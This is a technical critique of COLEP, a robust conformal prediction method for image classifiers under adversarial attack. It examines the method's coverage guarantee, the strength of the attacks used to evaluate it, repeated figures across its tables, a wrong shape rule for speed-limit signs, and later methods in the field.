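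Under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, ordinary conformal prediction fell below the target coverage on every dataset, while RSCP and COLEP stayed above it. Kang and colleagues then repeated the test with AutoAttack at the same budget. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from their figures, show the list length divided by the number of classes and the average number of wrong labels on a list (the list length minus the coverage).

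| Dataset | Method | Coverage | Labels per list | Share of all classes | Wrong labels per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, 12 classes | RSCP | 96.8% | 2.36 | 19.7% | 1.39 |
| | COLEP | 97.0% | 2.13 | 17.8% | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | RSCP | 91.0% | 3.56 | 35.6% | 2.65 |
| | COLEP | 92.3% | 2.55 | 25.5% | 1.63 |
| AwA2, 50 classes | RSCP | 92.3% | 5.98 | 12.0% | 5.06 |
| | COLEP | 95.2% | 4.57 | 9.1% | 3.62 |

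COLEP's lists are 10% shorter than RSCP's on GTSRB, 28% shorter on CIFAR-10 and 24% shorter on AwA2, with slightly higher coverage each time. Compared with the lists on the other datasets, those on AwA2 are long when measured in labels but short as a share of the classes. Neither measure shows whether animals are harder or easier to defend than signs, because most of the 50 animals are easy to rule out for any given picture, and an ℓ2 change of 0.25 is seven times fainter on AwA2's larger images.

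Coverage above the target isn't an advantage in itself, since both systems could have returned shorter lists and still reached 90%. With the random score that Kang and colleagues use, a mild attack can raise coverage. If the classifier is certain of the right label, its score is u, and a threshold of 0.9 excludes it one time in ten. If an attack lowers the probability to 0.8, the score can't exceed 0.8, so the threshold never excludes the label.

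### A gap in the coverage guarantee

The most serious problem with COLEP is its guarantee of 90% coverage. COLEP uses a separate yes-or-no question for each class, such as "is this a truck?", and calibrates a threshold for each question on all the calibration images, whereas RSCP calibrates one threshold for the true label. COLEP's final list contains every class for which "yes" passes the threshold.

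Each question's threshold ensures that the correct answer passes for 90% of all images. But nine in ten CIFAR-10 images are not trucks, so the truck threshold can reach 90% on those alone and fail on every truck. Kang and colleagues' proof bounds the chance of missing an image's own class by the largest error rate of any question over all images. This step is invalid because a question's errors may all fall on images that belong to its class.

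Coverage can drop to about 1% if the classifier has learned nothing. Suppose it gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every picture. On the truck question, "no" then has a probability of 0.9, so the 900 calibration images of other things get scores between 0 and 0.9, and the 100 trucks get scores between 0.9 and 1. The threshold is the 901st lowest score, which is the lowest truck score. A new truck has about a 1 in 101 chance of scoring no higher than that. The same is true for the other nine classes, so nearly every list is empty. With the same classifier, ordinary conformal prediction would have reached 90% coverage by returning long lists.

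The certified coverage has the same fault. No attack can change the output of a classifier that ignores its input, so by COLEP's formulas such a classifier would have a certified coverage of at least 80% at any attack budget. In the published abstract, Kang and colleagues report certified coverage up to 12% higher than RSCP's on GTSRB, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on AwA2. These gains can't be taken at face value, because RSCP's figure concerns only the true label, while COLEP's comes from questions to which the answer is mostly "no".

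In the table's measured results, the true label was on the final list more than 90% of the time. These results do not depend on the proof. COLEP's networks are far better than the useless classifier in the example.

Calibrating each class's threshold only on images of that class can also repair the guarantee. AwA2 would need more calibration data for this, because 1,000 images give about 20 per animal, so each threshold would be the 19th lowest of 20 scores.

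A smaller fault would remain, because COLEP weights its circuits by how well they do on the calibration set and then uses the same images to set the thresholds. Conformal prediction requires a score that is fixed before the thresholds are set. The effect is probably slight, since there are only three or four weights and about a thousand images, and using separate images for the two steps would remove it.

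### What the attack was trying to do

If the guarantee were valid, no attack within the budget could push coverage below 90%, and using a weak attack would matter much less. Without a valid guarantee, a stronger attack might push coverage below the measured value.

In the main text, Kang and colleagues describe an adaptive PGD attack on the complete system. According to their appendix, the attack maximizes the main classifier's cross-entropy plus a similar loss for the attribute detectors. Attacking both is better than attacking the main classifier alone, as the CARE researchers did on AwA2, but the combined loss isn't the loss of COLEP's final output. To remove a stop sign's label from the list, an attacker has to lower the corrected probability of "stop sign". An attack on the separate losses may use part of the allowed perturbation on detectors that hardly affect that probability. The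 circuits consist of sums and products, so PGD could attack the corrected probability directly.

The attack on RSCP targeted only one classifier and could use the whole budget on it. COLEP's small lead in coverage may therefore come from a less efficient attack on COLEP.

Kang and colleagues probably tested both systems with an attack that was too weak for smoothed scores. They applied PGD with the same parameters to all three methods, whereas Gendler and colleagues had tested RSCP with a version of PGD designed for smoothed classifiers. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reports that this specialised version is stronger than plain PGD against smoothed scores. AutoAttack doesn't resolve the question, because its standard version is unsuitable for systems that add random noise.

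None of these attacks is designed to lengthen the lists, although list length is the main result. A loss that targets the true label may leave a list short but wrong. In 2025, *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* introduced OPSA, an attack that maximises the classifier's uncertainty so that the lists grow. It produced more uncertainty than earlier attacks did against several defences. The existing results do not show whether COLEP's advantage in list length would survive such an attack.

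### Repeated and missing figures

Besides the AutoAttack results, Kang and colleagues published PGD results on GTSRB for three target levels, again at a budget of 0.25:

| Target | RSCP coverage | RSCP labels | COLEP coverage | COLEP labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 90.29% | 1.63 | 90.53% | 1.34 |
| 90% | 96.82% | 2.36 | 97.02% | 2.13 |
| 95% | 98.29% | 2.96 | 98.59% | 2.53 |

All four figures in the middle row match the AutoAttack result for GTSRB to the last published digit. Two different attacks are very unlikely to produce the same coverage and list length for both systems, averaged over three seeds, so someone probably copied one set of results into the wrong table. If so, GTSRB has either no AutoAttack result or no PGD result at the 90% target. The error doesn't affect CIFAR-10 or AwA2, and COLEP also returned shorter lists at the other two targets.

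A slide presentation by Kang and colleagues adds to the confusion. It gives coverage on GTSRB under an ℓ2 attack:

| ℓ2 budget | Ordinary conformal prediction | With smoothing | COLEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 31.18% | 83.06% | 95.08% |
| 0.25 | 4.84% | 75.04% | 93.24% |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 54.78% | 88.04% |

At 0.25, the paper reports 96.82% for RSCP and 97.02% for COLEP. The RSCP figure is almost 22 points higher than the slide's figure for the smoothed system. The most likely explanation is that the slides use the ordinary threshold and the paper uses the raised one, but Kang and colleagues do not say so. If so, COLEP's lead is much larger when neither system allows for the attack. If only the smoothed system used the ordinary threshold on the slides, the comparison would be unfair to it.

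Kang and colleagues also left out standard deviations, reasoning that their samples were large enough to keep the variance low. That is only partly true of coverage. Even with unlimited test images, choosing a different set of 1,000 calibration images moves coverage by up to about 1.9 points either way in 95% of cases. Averaging over three seeds reduces this variation but does not remove it, whereas Gendler and colleagues averaged over 50 random splits. COLEP's 1.3-point lead in coverage on CIFAR-10 could be partly due to chance. Its 0.2-point lead on GTSRB amounts to about eight images if the test set was the 3,888-image one that the KEMLP researchers used, and GTSRB has 30 images of a single sign.

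The differences in list length are more reliable. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* reports CIFAR-100 results in which the standard deviation of the list length was below 1% of its average. If COLEP's results vary about as much, even the 10% difference on GTSRB is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### The square speed-limit sign

Kang and colleagues give three examples of their shape rules for GTSRB: stop signs are octagons, "turn left" signs are round and speed-limit signs are square. The third is wrong, because German speed-limit signs are round. American ones are rectangular, which may explain the mistake. The rule table in their published code would show whether the error affected the experiments or only the text.

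If it did, the effect depends on how they labelled the images for the shape detectors. They may have derived the labels from the same table, so that every speed-limit sign counted as square. The "square" detector would then have learned to recognise speed-limit signs. This could even help COLEP, because if its 12 classes are the ones in CARE, eight are round, and the false label would separate the three speed limits from the other five. The results would then be valid measurements, but they would not show that knowledge about real signs makes a classifier robust.

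If the detectors instead learned the true shapes, the rule would lower the probability of the correct answer for every genuine speed-limit sign. A probability of 0.9 would drop to 0.67 in the shape circuit, as in the stop-sign example. Calibration would compensate for some of this by raising the threshold, but that would make the lists longer. COLEP's results on GTSRB would then understate what correct rules can do.

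In either case, the damage affects only one of the three sign circuits. Kang and colleagues also measured certified coverage with each kind of rule on its own and found that the colour rules helped most on GTSRB. The rules for CIFAR-10 and AwA2 do not involve sign shapes.

### The case for COLEP

In addition to their experiments, Kang and colleagues prove that COLEP has higher coverage than its main classifier alone, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of images grows, provided that the detectors and rules are good enough. A rule counts as useful if it distinguishes between classes, so "stop sign implies octagon" would be useless if every sign were an octagon.

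The theorem on coverage assumes that the main classifier's yes-or-no answer on attacked images is wrong more than half the time for every class. None of the datasets tested can meet this assumption. The classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so at most one class can exceed one half. An image can therefore get at most two wrong answers, a no for its true class and a yes for a false one. With ten classes, at least 80% of the answers are right under any attack, and with 50 classes at least 96%.

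The theorem also assumes that the rules raise the probability of the true class on average. Only permissive rules, which go from attribute to class, can do that. COLEP allows them, but all the shape rules that Kang and colleagues spell out are preventative, which means they go from class to attribute. A second theorem, on accuracy, also assumes that the rules help in this way, but it doesn't require the main classifier to fail on attacked images.

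The experimental evidence is better. COLEP returned shorter lists than RSCP on three quite different datasets, and on GTSRB it did so at three target levels. Using all kinds of rule together gave higher certified coverage than using one kind. That comparison is fairer than the one with RSCP, because every version of COLEP calibrates in the same way. The extra running time was also small. A forward pass on AwA2 took 35.6 milliseconds instead of 35.2, but this assumes that the detectors run in parallel on suitable hardware and doesn't include training them.

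COLEP has more networks than RSCP, uses rules, and calibrates each class separately, so comparing the two does not show how much each difference contributes. Setting every rule weight to zero would isolate the effect of the rules, because eʷ is then 1 and the circuits return the main classifier's probabilities unchanged. The rules and detectors would account for the gain if the lists then became as long as RSCP's, but much of it would come from the calibration if they stayed short. Kang and colleagues do not report this test.

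A fair test should also compare COLEP with a stronger method. Kang and colleagues adopted the correction for sampling error from Yan and colleagues, but their published tables compare COLEP only with RSCP, not with the reshaped scores that shortened RSCP's lists so much. On CIFAR-10, the reshaped scores gave lists of 2.29 labels, against 2.55 for COLEP, but they were tested at half the perturbation budget and with a different network, so the two figures do not show which method is better.

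### Later methods

Most later work has tried to make robust lists shorter or faster to compute without knowledge rules. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski derive tighter limits on how much an attack can change a score. Their guarantee also covers an attacker who tampers with the calibration images or their labels, which COLEP and RSCP assume to be clean.

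In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) turn each noisy copy's score into a yes or no before counting. On CIFAR-10, this gave shorter lists than earlier methods and needed about 150 copies per image instead of around 10,000. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* uses a single noisy copy.

Other methods don't use noise. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* uses network verifiers and works for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, whereas RSCP and COLEP are limited to ℓ2. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks in which a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. This gives a lower limit on the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction for all budgets at once, so the evaluator can keep the shorter lists and still know a limit on how far an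 attack could lower coverage.

A simpler approach is to attack the calibration images too, which raises their scores and therefore the threshold. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that coverage changes steadily with the strength of the calibration attack, so an evaluator can choose a strength that keeps coverage within a target range across various test attacks. Adversarial training also shortened the lists of predicted labels. However, the result depends on how the real attack compares with the one used in calibration.

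These methods are hard to compare with COLEP because they have rarely been tested on the same datasets. Yan and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Neither used GTSRB or AwA2. The list of recent robust methods in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* includes RSCP and two successors but not COLEP. A direct comparison would be most natural on CIFAR-10, using the same network, an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 and an attack on each system's final scores.
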